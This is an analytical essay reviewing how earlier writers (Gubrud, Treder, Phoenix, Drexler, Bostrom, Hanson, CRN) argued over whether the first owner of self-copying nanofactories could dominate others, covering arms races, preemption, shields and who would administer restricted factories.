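Nuclear weapons take a huge research effort and a lot of industry, which other governments can track more easily than they could a weapons programme based on nanofactories. Engineers could also improve the new weapons quickly, because prototypes would be cheap. Once they settled on a design, factories could produce vast numbers overnight. A government that knew how many weapons its neighbour had today might not know how many it would face next week. Treder thought this uncertainty might make leaders cautious but could also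 tempt them to strike first.

In his essay he mostly predicts instability rather than domination, and he may well be right that such a world would be unstable. If governments did nothing to contain the technology, he expected more countries to have nanofactories than have nuclear weapons. He feared regional wars, repeated coups, civil wars and the break-up of nations into hostile groups. None of these countries or groups would be the sole owner of the technology. His claim about "total command" a year later applies only to a war in which just one side has the technology. In the same essay he wrote that a war between two equipped sides could last a relatively long time and kill billions.

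The early literature has the same ambiguity. In Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, commercial rivalry and secrecy turn into a military race among several countries, "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". Each country wants to be the sole owner of the technology, but it is far from clear that any of them would succeed.

### Gubrud's race between rough equals

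Eight years before Treder's essay, Gubrud had made the main argument against the prediction that a single power would dominate. He expected several countries to acquire molecular manufacturing at about the same time, and thought the real danger was what they would do to each other.

He reasoned from costs that a serious race would begin only when the goal looked reachable in perhaps five years of work. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead it, and Russia, China, India and Israel would be among those that joined. Even the United States would have to spend a great deal to gain a few years on its closest rivals, while countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might still finish not far behind. The leader would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors from rising.

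Near-simultaneous arrival is weaker protection against domination than it looks, because a gap of a few years is short in weapons development but long enough for hundreds of doublings at one a day. If two countries built their first nanofactories six months apart, the leader might reach its resource limit five months before the follower began. Gubrud did expect early systems to be slower and to need more energy and special feedstocks and facilities, which would reduce the leader's advantage. But the leader could still dominate unless the gap is short compared with the doubling time, or something else protects the follower in the meantime.

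Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to deter attack until nanosystems had become very refined, and he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then. He also thought that leaders of a democracy would probably recoil from an unprovoked war against a large country, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons.

Gubrud did not think this protection would last indefinitely. A country with nanofactories might build shelters for its whole population, make almost any number of interceptors, and find ways to disable an opponent's weapons before a war began. He wrote that an advanced power with all of these could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 with impunity. A country that had fallen behind could respond by building more warheads and hiding them better. By his count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he thought China or India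 could reach tens of thousands in a decade or so with conventional technology.

A decade is longer than the lead he allowed for, so this response would help a country that already had a large arsenal or saw the danger early, but would do much less for one without nuclear weapons. Deterrence might stop the first owner from conquering Russia and still leave most countries exposed.

Gubrud wrote that a country with a large enough lead could plausibly disarm every potential rival, perhaps with few casualties, but he found it implausible that anyone would ever have such a lead. Governments would still fear that someone might, and he called this fear "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race".

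To explain why the race would be dangerous, Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if surging ahead gains a country very little, because its rival will match the effort. A crisis is stable if mobilizing or attacking first gains very little. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises unstable.

In the arms race, a country that fell one generation of copying behind would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If copying took fifteen minutes, a government that hesitated for an hour would be sixteen to one behind, and Gubrud thought that a ratio of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. The race would slow down only when the competitors began to run out of matter and energy, possibly within hours. The fast doubling that makes a sole owner powerful also leaves equal rivals no time to think. A country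 that knew it had fewer resources would have a reason to start early and in secret, and a stronger country that noticed might attack before it lost its advantage.

The danger in a crisis would be greatest where opposing forces share space, mainly in the oceans and in orbit. During the Cold War, submarines were reassuring because they were hard to find, so neither side could hope to destroy them all at once. Gubrud expected huge numbers of cheap sensors to end this protection. As more machines crowded together, opponents would be closer to each other and strikes would take less time. An attacker that struck everywhere at once would gain an advantage before a warning could travel between the defender's units.

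Gubrud compared the transition to the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis. American planners spent much of that time preparing for a massive first strike, and long-range missiles cut warning times to minutes. The comparison supports his view that the transition is the dangerous part. It also shows that two rivals can get through one, though Gubrud thought a few accidents or bad decisions in 1962 could have led to nuclear war.

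Arms control might prevent the race, but it usually works by limiting the number of weapons, and a treaty limit of 1,000 would do little to restrain a country that could build 10,000 more in a week. Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007) quotes the physicist Jürgen Altmann as warning that making nearly unlimited arms at little cost "would contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control".

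Gubrud was somewhat more hopeful. He argued that the most threatening part of a build-up would be its mass, and that countries could promise not to produce that mass or prepare the facilities for it, then let others monitor them. The energy figures support his argument, since a country that diverted most of its electricity to nanofactories, or covered a desert with panels, would have trouble hiding it. Nanotechnology might also make inspection easier. According to a rapporteur's report quoted in Foresight Institute's *Security implications of nanotechnology*, nanoscale sensors were expected to strengthen the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. None of this would reveal a small stock of factories ready to multiply on command. Gubrud also expected countries to abandon a weak agreement in a serious crisis, and concluded that they would eventually need a single system of international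 security.

In 2003 Phoenix thought the safest way to avoid a lopsided race might be a single international development programme with tight technical controls. By 2014 he preferred gradual development by hobbyists and academics working in the open, because he thought it would be less likely to give one country a destabilizing lead and would leave society more time to adjust.

### What a self-sufficient country no longer needs

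Trade was the other safeguard in Treder's essay. A country that could make its own goods from local materials and its own energy from sunlight would need neither imports nor export markets, so it would have less incentive to stay on good terms with other countries. Treder thought the only security concern left would be military.

The old industries would also shrink. Treder put the world steel industry at over $700 billion and semiconductor billings at over $150 billion a year, and asked what would happen to those industries' jobs when people could make electronics at home for about a dollar a pound. China depended on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and he feared violent unrest there if money for Chinese goods stopped coming in.

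A self-sufficient country, however, has less reason to fight over oil or markets, and foreigners can't threaten it with an embargo. If every country became self-sufficient, economic domination would be harder because no country would depend on another. The first owner of molecular manufacturing gains power from trade dependence only while the technology is unevenly distributed, when the owner no longer needs other countries but they still need it.

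In this uneven case, according to Gubrud, poor countries that had relied on selling labour or raw materials would lose their markets and depend on advanced countries for access to the technology. If access was a political decision, he wrote, "the price could be political as well". He foresaw a partial return to imperialism, with major powers competing for client states. He also thought self-sufficient countries would probably still have reasons to fight. Molecular manufacturing would make it practical to extract resources on a large scale from the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is often disputed. At the same time, the decline of trade would remove a common interest in keeping the peace.

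### How a sole producer might keep its position

*Corporate Cornucopia* considers a company the most likely first owner, because almost every significant technology of recent decades had commercial origins. The paper assumes a rational company that tries to maximize profit while avoiding the worst risks, and that has a few years before anyone successfully imitates it.

The company's first problem is price. High prices would encourage rivals to develop their own nanofactories, prices close to cost would earn little, and either could attract an antitrust case. The paper's solution is to make the business look expensive. After secretly building a nanofactory, the company would borrow heavily and keep spending publicly on research supposedly meant to invent one. Meanwhile, it would sell diamonds, slightly better computers and carbon nanotubes as if they were by-products of that research. Competitors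 would conclude that the field was costly and slow, and the company would hire many of the experts they needed.

High costs would also make high profits seem more acceptable. The paper argues that people object to large profit margins more than to large profits. A 200 per cent markup brings in $200 on a product that costs $100 to make, but only $20 on one that costs $10.

The company could sell the same product at several prices. Buyers in poor regions would get cheaper versions with built-in locators that disabled the product outside the licensed area. This would let more people afford the products and let the company charge each group of customers close to the most that group could pay.

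A patent on the nanofactory itself would give only limited control, because foreign countries and criminal organizations would be tempted to violate it and use pirated factories to build unpatented designs. Broad patents on components might be more useful. Even if a court eventually overturned one, delaying competitors by a few months could be very valuable in such a fast-moving field.

The paper proposes earning early revenue from floating solar platforms that make fuel from seawater and carbon dioxide. One country's refusal to buy this fuel would hardly matter, because oil sells on a world market and the company could sell to someone else. The first company might also claim enough sunlight to supply the world and then support environmental laws against tapping any more. Later competitors would then have to pay more for energy, which would lower the follower's limit in the ten-day example.

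Parts of this plan are ingenious, but others are hard to believe. Thousands of employees would have to keep an extremely valuable secret, or at least avoid reconstructing it from the parts they know. Creditors would have to lend more and more to a company that hid its main asset from them. The paper itself expects governments to treat the technology as a national security matter and try to seize or steal it. Its proposed defences include self-destructing factories and dividing the knowledge so that no employee knows enough to build one. These might stop a thief, but a government could also arrest the company's directors, freeze its accounts and change the law.

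Phoenix expected monopoly pricing to destroy the monopoly, because high prices would encourage the same black market that a ban would. The company would therefore be most secure if it kept prices low, but this would reduce its dominance.

### How much depends on assumed costs

Economic dominance also depends on what other people's factories can do when the first self-copying one appears. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, deliberately avoided judging whether assemblers would work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described five situations, each adding an assumption to the one before:

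- **Atomic precision.** Manufacturers can place some atoms where they want. Many new products may follow, such as cheaper sensors, but the economy works much as before.
- **General plants.** Factories that can make many kinds of product replace most specialized ones, as general-purpose computers replaced most specialized signal processors.
- **Local production.** Small, almost fully automated plants in or near homes do most manufacturing.
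- **Over-capacity.** Local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, like home computers. Design, marketing and regulation then make up most of a product's cost.
- **Self-reproduction.** A local plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson raised the possibility of a large, sudden military or commercial advantage only in the last case. He thought its size would depend on costs just before the breakthrough, and its suddenness on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether product designs were available.

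The cost of manufacturing before self-copying factories arrive gets little attention in the domination argument, but it could matter as much as the factories' doubling time. If a machine costs $1,000 to make in an ordinary factory and $1 in a self-copying one, the first owner has a thousandfold cost advantage. If cheap general plants have already brought the price down to $2, the advantage is only twofold. And if there is over-capacity, with most plants sitting idle, the ability to build more quickly is worth little. The argument for dominance therefore depends on self-copying factories arriving before other kinds of automated manufacturing become cheap. Hanson allowed that self-reproduction might itself cause over-capacity, perhaps soon, but he considered the milder scenarios more likely.

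Like self-copying, owning standards can bring economic power. In the local production scenario, Hanson expected any company that owned the standards for home plants to hold a commanding position, as Intel and Microsoft did in personal computers. That power could last long after home plants had become common, because the plants would still depend on the company's rules.

### Why an administrator's advantage would not expire

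Writers who warned about whoever first acquired molecular manufacturing often also warned about whoever would administer it, sometimes in the same paragraph. In IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, Treder warns of an unstable arms race between competing powers, and then of restrictions that could widen the gap between rich and poor. Treder also warns, in IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, that attempts to control the technology could lead to abusive restrictions and constant surveillance. Nanotechnology Now expects governments and businesses to want control partly to maintain artificial scarcity, keeping goods expensive after they have become cheap to make.

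The first possessor is powerful because nobody else has factories, so its advantage shrinks once a follower's factories catch up. The ten-day calculation applies only to this case. An administrator that could refuse designs or switch factories off could be powerful even if everybody had factories. Under CRN's scheme, a country with a billion restricted factories still couldn't use them to build weapons that the administrator had rejected. It would need an unrestricted factory to begin catching up.

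Measures against one danger can therefore make the other worse. Distributing unrestricted factories widely would end a possessor's monopoly, but it would add competitors to Gubrud's arms race. Putting every factory under one administrator might prevent that race, but whoever held the signing key would have an advantage that did not run out after ten days. The company in *Corporate Cornucopia* would hold both kinds of power, since it would be the only producer and its products would stop working wherever it had not licensed them.

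## Using an early lead to keep others from building the technology

A signing key controls only the factories that check for the signature, so every scheme for controlling nanofactories must also deal with a second group that learns to build one. The options range from the mildest, making sure that few people want to try, to the harshest, attacking those who do before they succeed.

### Why CRN feared the second project

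Phoenix and Treder gave no argument for their view that a second, independent project would be easier and more dangerous than the first. They promised to analyse the issue in later papers.

A second project might be easier because its developers know that at least one route works, while the first developers have to try many without knowing whether any does. The second group can also read what the first published, hire people who have left, and perhaps buy computers and instruments that the first group's factories made. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States, working partly from stolen American designs. A second project is also more dangerous, mostly because a group that builds its own factory when it could have a restricted one probably wants to do something the restrictions prevent.

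CRN's remedy, distributing restricted factories widely, would reduce the motive for a second project. But the factories might also help such a project by supplying a hidden laboratory with excellent pumps, sensors and computers. Phoenix and Treder saw part of this problem and wanted careful control over any product that could manipulate molecules, even while its designer was still working on it.

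They also thought that research leading to molecular manufacturing would probably need careful monitoring and control. This would add a lot to a scheme based on a lock, since somebody would have to watch chemistry and biotechnology laboratories in every country, including those whose governments refused to cooperate. The paper does not specify who would do this or what would happen if they found something.

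### Drexler's cautious leader

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) calls whoever develops assemblers first the "leading force". He expects it to be an organization controlled by one or more governments, and asks what it should do if it means well. He has the Western democracies in mind, with the Soviet Union as their rival.

The leader's main problem is that, however well it prepared, somebody would be able to build a dangerous replicator before anybody could build a defence against it. The replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Building the defence would also require assemblers.

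To get through this period, the leader would release limited assemblers and sealed laboratories, which would remove most honest reasons for starting a second project. Drexler also suggested hiding how the first assemblers were built. He expected engineers to build them with specially designed proteins, which better machines would soon make obsolete. The leader could divide the work so that each person knew only a small part, then destroy the protein designs. The leader would no longer need the designs by then, but a follower would have to rediscover how to build the first assemblers.

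Drexler thought these tactics could only delay other people, because the desire for power would keep them trying until they succeeded. Stopping them indefinitely would take detailed policing of the whole world, which he called "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

Delaying other projects is much easier than preventing them permanently. Suppose one serious secret project begins each year, and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one in time. The chance that they find all of them is about 60 per cent over ten years, but only 8 per cent over fifty. Inspection might therefore protect a leader that needs ten years to finish its defences, but it would be unlikely to protect for long a leader that is not developing any.

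Drexler's proposed defences were active shields, the artificial immune system for the biosphere that Joy later criticized. Designers would run both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories, setting new replicators against new shields, and would later test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler took encouragement from biology, where cells and bodies have often held off invaders despite a billion years of competition. He also pointed out that a defender fights on prepared ground with stockpiled resources. If automated engineering worked a million times faster than human engineers, he argued, one year's use of it would be worth a million years of progress. But this estimate counts only thinking time, not the time needed for the laboratory contests and the trials in space.

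Drexler considered several other strategies and rejected them:

- **Conquest.** The leader would have to occupy hostile countries armed with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever. Nobody could be sure that it would hold back its own research.
- **A balance of power.** Countries had survived falling several years behind in older technologies, but with fast replicators a lag of one day could be fatal.
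- **Joint development with the Soviet Union.** Sharing the technology might keep the two sides equal, but Drexler compared them to two gunmen with weapons drawn. Their power is balanced, and the one who shoots first can still win.

He settled on a lead large enough that the leader would not panic. The leader would use the time to build shields, run the work through institutions as open as their mission allowed, and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory.

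Drexler's case for shields, however, relies on a less peaceful assumption. In the preceding chapter, he expects the leader to be far stronger than anyone else for a while. He writes that unless the leader is sure of winning an arms race, it will probably use that strength "to ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". Shields, like a police force, would then face only attackers who had gathered resources in secret, not attacks backed by the resources of half a continent.

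If the leader leaves other governments alone, some of them will probably build assemblers, and the shields will face the kind of open arms race whose outcome Drexler considered hard to predict. Stopping those governments would mean abandoning the cautious plan. A leader probably could not avoid this choice for long.

### Whether a shield can only defend

Drexler defined an active shield as an automated or partly automated system that protects without threatening. His example was a defence against nuclear missiles. Ordinary space weapons that can shoot down missiles can also destroy an opponent's defences or stop the opponent from launching anything, so Drexler proposed a system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and couldn't tell which side had launched them. No general would command it from day to day, and it would protect both sides. Other countries could inspect its main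 designs and components without learning how to make them.

If this works, it is because a thousand missiles in flight are easy to recognize and a shield can wait to act until it detects them. A second nanofactory project might occupy one building, look like a biotechnology laboratory and do no harm until it had succeeded. A shield that acted only against attacks would not stop such a project. To do so, it would have to see inside buildings in other countries, determine the purpose of the work there, and disable it. An immune system is a reasonable model for a defence against loose replicators, but stopping a laboratory would be more like a police raid in another country.

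In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected a major nuclear power to alarm its rivals if it built bomb shelters for its whole population. A country that can survive retaliation has less reason to refrain from attacking. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to build shelters at any time, and nuclear states might then be unable to resist doing the same.

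Joy's comparison with autoimmune disease implied that a shield could be dangerous even if nobody misused it. According to Freitas, who had argued for such defences, Joy replied to him in late 2000 that a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

Freitas answered that defences against replicators should be feasible with significant effort, and that a ban would hold back their development. This is a good reason to study defences, but it doesn't show that a worldwide shield would be safe. To work, a shield would have to be nearly everywhere, act without waiting for human approval and destroy what it identified as a threat. Drexler wanted to make such systems reliable by giving them redundant parts. He acknowledged that redundancy is useless if all the parts share a fatal design error, and recommended using several different designs and testing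 them well. But if every design relied on the same mistaken idea of what a threat looks like, they could all attack the wrong thing.

Others who took the danger seriously were also uneasy. In an essay in Nanotechnology Now (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal". He admitted that at first he had nothing better to offer, and he called the alternative he eventually devised insane in its own way.

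### Striking before a rival is ready

A leader without a working shield could still act against its rivals directly. In the arms-race scenario from *Unbounding the Future*, several governments come to consider doing so. Japan builds the first device for manipulating molecules and keeps its methods secret. Europe and then the United States follow, also keeping their work secret.

All these powers are allies of some sort, and none is especially hostile. But their military planners have to prepare for what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. They run war games and "come away shaken". The longer they look, the more ways they find for a technologically superior power to move safely against all its opponents at once, with or without killing people. Defences seem possible in principle, "but not in time". The scenario breaks off with neither negotiations nor weapons development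 ahead of the other.

The scenario assumes that a safe first move exists, so it is not evidence that one would. But it makes a plausible case that friendly governments could reach this point without anyone wanting a war.

Gubrud doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to make such a move. One that did would soon have to choose between imposing its world order and facing a rival armed with the same technology. He also described how an attack might begin without an obvious act of war. Devices as small as tiny insects could enter a country in advance and quietly disable its weapons, or swarm onto them at a set time. Governments usually tolerate spying in peacetime, or at least don't answer it with nuclear weapons. But a country that had fallen behind would have a strong reason to treat the discovery of these devices as an attack, because it might be the last warning before the country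 lost the ability to fight.

In a 2014 interview with GiveWell, Phoenix explained why a government might strike first. Defences made with molecular manufacturing might not stop weapons made with it, and both might change too quickly for governments to rely on mutually assured destruction. A government that expected another country to acquire nanofactories might therefore devastate that country's technological base, or impose "massively intrusive surveillance" on it.

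One reason a government might choose such broad measures is that it couldn't find the project itself. Phoenix thought a secret state programme might succeed in as little as ten years and give no warning. He pointed out that it wouldn't necessarily need leading physicists and chemists, so outsiders might not be able to detect it by noticing that those scientists had stopped publishing. A government that can't find the laboratory can only attack the industries that might support it or watch everybody who might work there.

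The same secrecy makes a first strike less attractive. The attacker might not know whether it had destroyed the project, or whether there had been one at all. Any surviving researchers would have a much stronger reason to finish their work.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out conditions under which he thought preemptive force would be justified. The paper concerns dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general assembler, and that dangerous replicators were much easier to make than a reliable defence against them. Designs for the replicators might already be on the internet, and other laboratories would soon have their own assemblers because most of the research was public.

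In that situation, Bostrom expected somebody to release a replicator eventually and destroy the biosphere. He concluded that the only option was to stop assemblers from spreading until defences were in place. Under his proposal, countries would accept thorough monitoring and temporary limits on how they used assemblers, but not necessarily a ban. Those that refused would face persuasion and pressure, and finally force. He argued that merely deciding to develop the technology without adequate regulation would count as aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked.

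Bostrom wanted the public to discuss this case in advance. Democracies would find it hard to act without some public support, and they could not safely wait for a demonstration of the danger, since it might kill everyone. He also favoured a gentler approach he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

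If all of Bostrom's conditions held, it would be hard to argue that every country should be free to develop the technology. But a government would have to decide whether they held before anyone had seen the weapon, and its information about foreign laboratories would probably be poor. His example also depends on replicators that can live in the wild, which Phoenix and Drexler later argued would take much extra work to make. If that work took years, there would be more time for measures short of war.

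The government judging the danger might also benefit from remaining the technology's only owner. A leader that wanted to dominate its rivals could give the same reasons Bostrom gave. His limits on the use of force would help only if the leader chose to obey them or someone else could enforce them.

### A single authority over every laboratory

Permanently preventing rival projects might require something close to what Bostrom called a singleton, an arrangement with only one independent agent at the highest level of organization. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain many independent groups and individuals.

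Bostrom introduced the idea of a single highest authority in an appendix about competition in the distant future. He feared that beings who spent some of their resources on things people value, such as play, would lose out to beings who spent everything on competing, and he thought a single authority might be the only way to change the terms of that competition. He did not propose it as a way to control assemblers. But a coalition that could inspect every country and overrule any that refused would already be the highest authority on assemblers, and other countries would have little protection if it extended that authority to other subjects.

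Bostrom also warned that a misguided world government might use surveillance or mind control to make itself safe from revolt and permanently halt progress. For nanotechnology, he recommended gradually replacing unilateral strength with an integrated international security system, but left the choice of policies to others.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter from the early 2020s, revisits Drexler's shields with much more concern about who would own them. It warns that such a shield would amount to "a permanent military takeover". The chapter argues that a powerful central body would attract people who want power, and that outsiders could threaten or extort its honest members. A country that expected such a body to form might also attack first to avoid becoming its victim.

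Their alternative is a set of separate shields that monitor one another as well as everyone else. Sensors would keep their data encrypted and reveal it only if they detected agreed signs of danger, as a bomb-sniffing dog reports explosives but nothing else about a bag. If one shield attacked without cause, the others would be used together to stop it. It would be harder to detect a shield's owner secretly reading private data, because this would leave no visible trace.

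This would restrain domination better than a single leader's shield, but only once several powers had shields of comparable strength. The authors concede that one side might deploy its shield before the others, and that they have "no simple answer" to the resulting incentive to strike first. They add that any power able to deploy a restrained monitoring system could deploy an unrestrained one. Their example is ThinThread, a US National Security Agency prototype that would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

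The stronger ways of keeping others from building the technology would all require a force that could probably also coerce governments. To stop every rival project, it would have to find hidden laboratories in any country, overcome their defenses, and keep their owners from starting again. A government that couldn't protect a secret laboratory from such a force probably couldn't protect its ministries or power stations either. Whoever commanded the force could use the same threat to demand trade concessions, territory or a change of government.

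Drexler expected the leading force to hold more concentrated power than anyone in history, and relied on democratic institutions with effective checks and balances to restrain it. Those checks would have to work from inside the leading force, because no outside power could resist a leader that had stopped every rival.

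## Who would administer access, and the danger from the administrator

Drexler would have left control with the leading force and relied on its own institutions to restrain it. CRN's founders wanted a body created to run the system, with authority over every nanofactory in legal use. In their 2003 paper on the restricted nanofactory, they described what this administrator would do but left the question of who it should be to later papers.

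### Four powers in one office

In Phoenix and Treder's proposal, the administrator would mainly approve designs, track factories, switch factories off remotely and license exceptions, such as prototypes not yet approved. It could also require tracking devices in the products, and on rare occasions it might add a new kind of nanoscale machinery to the kits that designers used.

Existing institutions already hold similar powers. Drug regulators approve products, governments register cars, phone networks block stolen handsets, and professional boards license engineers. But these are separate bodies with narrow fields, and courts in most democracies can overrule them. CRN's administrator would hold all four powers over almost everything people made.

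The administrator would also have to settle matters well beyond product safety. Phoenix and Treder expected further rules to protect existing commercial and military interests, and wrote that national security would "demand limits on the weapons that can be produced". Unless those limits amounted to a ban, somebody would have to decide which governments could make which weapons, and how many. An administrator with that job would be among the most powerful institutions in the world even if it never abused its position.

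### Guardians, traders and sharers

Phoenix had begun working on who should run such a system in late 2002. In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (2002), he drew on Jane Jacobs's argument in *Systems of Survival* that governments and traders follow different codes of conduct, and that both do badly when people mix the two codes. Phoenix called these codes Guardian and Commercial ethics, and added a third, Information ethics, for people who copy and share.

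He tied each code to a kind of exchange. When a thief steals a car, the owner loses what the thief gains, so an organization that protects against such losses needs force, secrecy and loyalty. If one farmer has spare wheat and another has spare eggs, both gain by trading, so traders need honesty and respect for contracts. If a programmer gives away a program, every copy can help somebody and the programmer still has the original, so sharers do best by publishing everything.

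| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Preventing loss | Creating wealth through trade | Spreading what people can copy freely |
| Force | Relies on it | Shuns it | Shuns it |
| Openness | Deceives when the task requires it | Honest with customers and suppliers | Publishes everything |
| Authority | Obeys a hierarchy | Keeps contracts | Shuns it |
| When it overreaches | Tries to control everything | Tries to own everything | Tries to make everything free, even secrets |

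Jacobs called organizations that mix the codes "monstrous moral hybrids". One of her examples was a police department that tried to become more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and the officers made many false arrests. The bonus would have made sense for a sales team, but it gave people who were allowed to use force a reason to misuse it.

Phoenix then applied the three codes to nanofactories in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002). He and Treder developed the argument into a conference paper, "Three Systems of Ethics", later retitled "Three Systems of Action". The extracts in Mutantti's *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), a Finnish blog post, describe the three systems as taking, trading and sharing, and conclude that all three kinds of institution must have a part.

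There is a case against letting companies, volunteers or guardians run the system alone. Companies would pay for much of the development, but they have no obligation to people who can't afford their products, and they tend to ignore harms that don't appear in their accounts. Volunteers would design useful things and give them away, including some that ought to stay secret. Guardians would take precautions that the others wouldn't, but they distrust novelty. Phoenix thought total control would prevent the relief of "vast amounts of human suffering".

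Phoenix's practical model was the internet. A government agency created it, companies and their customers paid for much of its growth, and hobbyist programmers improved it without pay. A network of nanofactories could work much the same way, with governments regulating it, companies charging tolls, and volunteers adding free designs. Phoenix expected the volunteers to resent regulation, and hoped that the long training needed to design nanofactory products would teach them some responsibility.

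Before writing these papers, Phoenix had proposed a single "interlateral organization" with a branch for each of the three groups. He described it in *Administering Nanotechnology*, an online Foresight Institute post based on discussions with Robert Chappell. Each branch would work out its own answer to a policy question, and the three would then negotiate a compromise. The organization would certify products and developers, inspect military programmes, and handle "education, propaganda, and media relations". Its security branch would include all the major industrial countries, and its commercial branch might resemble a large consortium.

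By December 2002 he thought even separate branches inside one organization would be hard to maintain, because leading soldiers is so different from leading programmers. He now wanted several organizations with clear lines of responsibility.

This is a good account of why a police force shouldn't have to earn its own income, but it is much less clear about what happens when the organizations disagree, since only one of them would be allowed to use force. Phoenix wanted a "nanotech police" able to act against random people and their property, and wrote that it was "crucial that such an organization be incorruptible". For this he relied partly on Guardian rules such as refusing to trade and keeping outsiders at a distance. Those rules might well prevent bribery, but Guardians are also supposed to obey, and to deceive people when the task requires it, which would help a commander who wanted to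 use the force for himself.

Phoenix expected an organization that overreached to fail eventually, as the Soviet Union did after decades of trying to run an economy by command. But he thought nanotechnology would develop too quickly for such a slow correction. If one organization seized power where it didn't belong and held it for even a few years, others might resort to "a radical and destructive solution".

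### A global body that nobody owns

In October 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) publicly called for a new international system to administer molecular nanotechnology. *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) reports that Treder presented the "Three Systems" paper at a conference in Darmstadt, Germany. CRN believed that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks. Treder said that building one might take as long as twenty years, and that the technology could arrive sooner. That twenty-year period ended in 2023, and neither the administrator nor the technology exists.

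CRN also opposed monopoly control. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, Treder (2006) listed five parts of responsible use, the second of which was to prevent a monopoly "by one nation, one bloc of nations, or one multinational corporation". The first was to prevent a new arms race, and the other three concerned sharing the benefits, protecting the environment and avoiding economic disruption.

The rule is sensible, but it doesn't mention a world body. An international administrator that held the only signing key would satisfy its wording and still have more control over production than most national monopolies ever had.

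The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt was more willing to accept a monopoly. She proposed a treaty organization called IntelRep with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicating machines. Since many people wanted to ban these machines, she argued, it would be better to let one organization develop them. Any country or company could join. IntelRep would sell its products to members for resale, and member countries would let it monitor companies within their borders that worked on molecular nanotechnology. If investors valued its exclusive rights at $100 billion, a share offering could pay for three well-funded laboratories in different parts of the world.

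IntelRep would have a large income of its own, so it would not need governments to renew its budget every year. It would also be close to what Jacobs warned about, a police force with something to sell. Any independent inventor would be both a possible danger to the public and a threat to IntelRep's revenue, and its inspectors could easily confuse the two.

### The lock's exception

People in this small field knew that power corrupts. Foresight Institute's *Tihamer Toth-Fejel on Abuse of Power* describes a position paper that starts from Lord Acton's warning on the subject. *The Need For Limits*, an essay on molecular manufacturing, restated that warning as "Complete lack of limits leads to unlimited destruction". It argued that once the technology had removed many of today's physical limits, the most important remaining limits would be human.

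CRN's clearest statement about domination was in the 2003 paper, where Phoenix and Treder wrote that if "the wrong people" could manufacture anything they wanted, "they could rule the world, or cause massive destruction in the attempt". They had in mind hostile governments and angry individuals, both of which the lock was supposed to stop. They were not writing about the administrator, but it could sign any design it liked, so it too would be able to manufacture anything it wanted.

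Even a well-intentioned administrator would probably find it hard to keep a promise to build only what everyone else was allowed to build. Its engineers might have to build a suspicious design to learn what it does, and its police would want better equipment than the people they had to arrest. Whoever built the first locked factory would also need a machine capable of building an unlocked one. Drexler's sealed laboratories would allow the tests without letting anything dangerous out, but they wouldn't equip the police. Some exemption is therefore likely, and even a small one would be dangerous, because one unlocked factory can make more.

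The administrator would also know a great deal about everyone else. It could use each factory's connection to the central controller to record what every household built and when. It could see prototypes that inventors hadn't shown to anyone. A group that wanted to organize against it would have to order equipment through the administrator's own catalogue or find another source.

An administrator with unlocked factories could watch people directly. In *Nanotechnology*, an overview for the Global Challenges Foundation, Snodin (2021) warned that the mature technology could enable "ultra-powerful surveillance and highly destructive weapons". Phoenix and Treder named surveillance networks, aerospace weapons and microscopic antipersonnel devices as products of special concern. An administrator would have good reasons to keep all of these from the public, but a dishonest one could still make them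 for itself.

The scheme's safety would therefore depend on how people inside the administering organization behaved, and the lock would do nothing to improve that. An administrator wouldn't necessarily want to dominate anyone, since many officials have access to dangerous things and never misuse them.

### A government that can do without its people

Rulers have usually needed many other people to fight, produce things and pay taxes, and those people can make trouble by refusing. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that assemblers combined with advanced AI could remove this dependence. Most workers make, move or grow things, and a state with assemblers would not need them to. AI could then replace engineers, officials and even leaders. Such a state could "discard people" instead of having to control them.

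Drexler thought a state's treatment of people it no longer needed would depend on why the state existed. A democracy that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or bureaucrats might leave them freer than before, but a state that existed to exploit people would lose its reason to keep them alive. He pointed out that totalitarian governments had killed millions of their own citizens even when they still needed workers.

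States that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison, because even the richest of them still needs police officers, soldiers and foreign buyers for its oil. Several of these states collect little tax from their citizens and have given them little say in government, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An independent income seems to make it easier for a government to ignore people, without making it inevitable.

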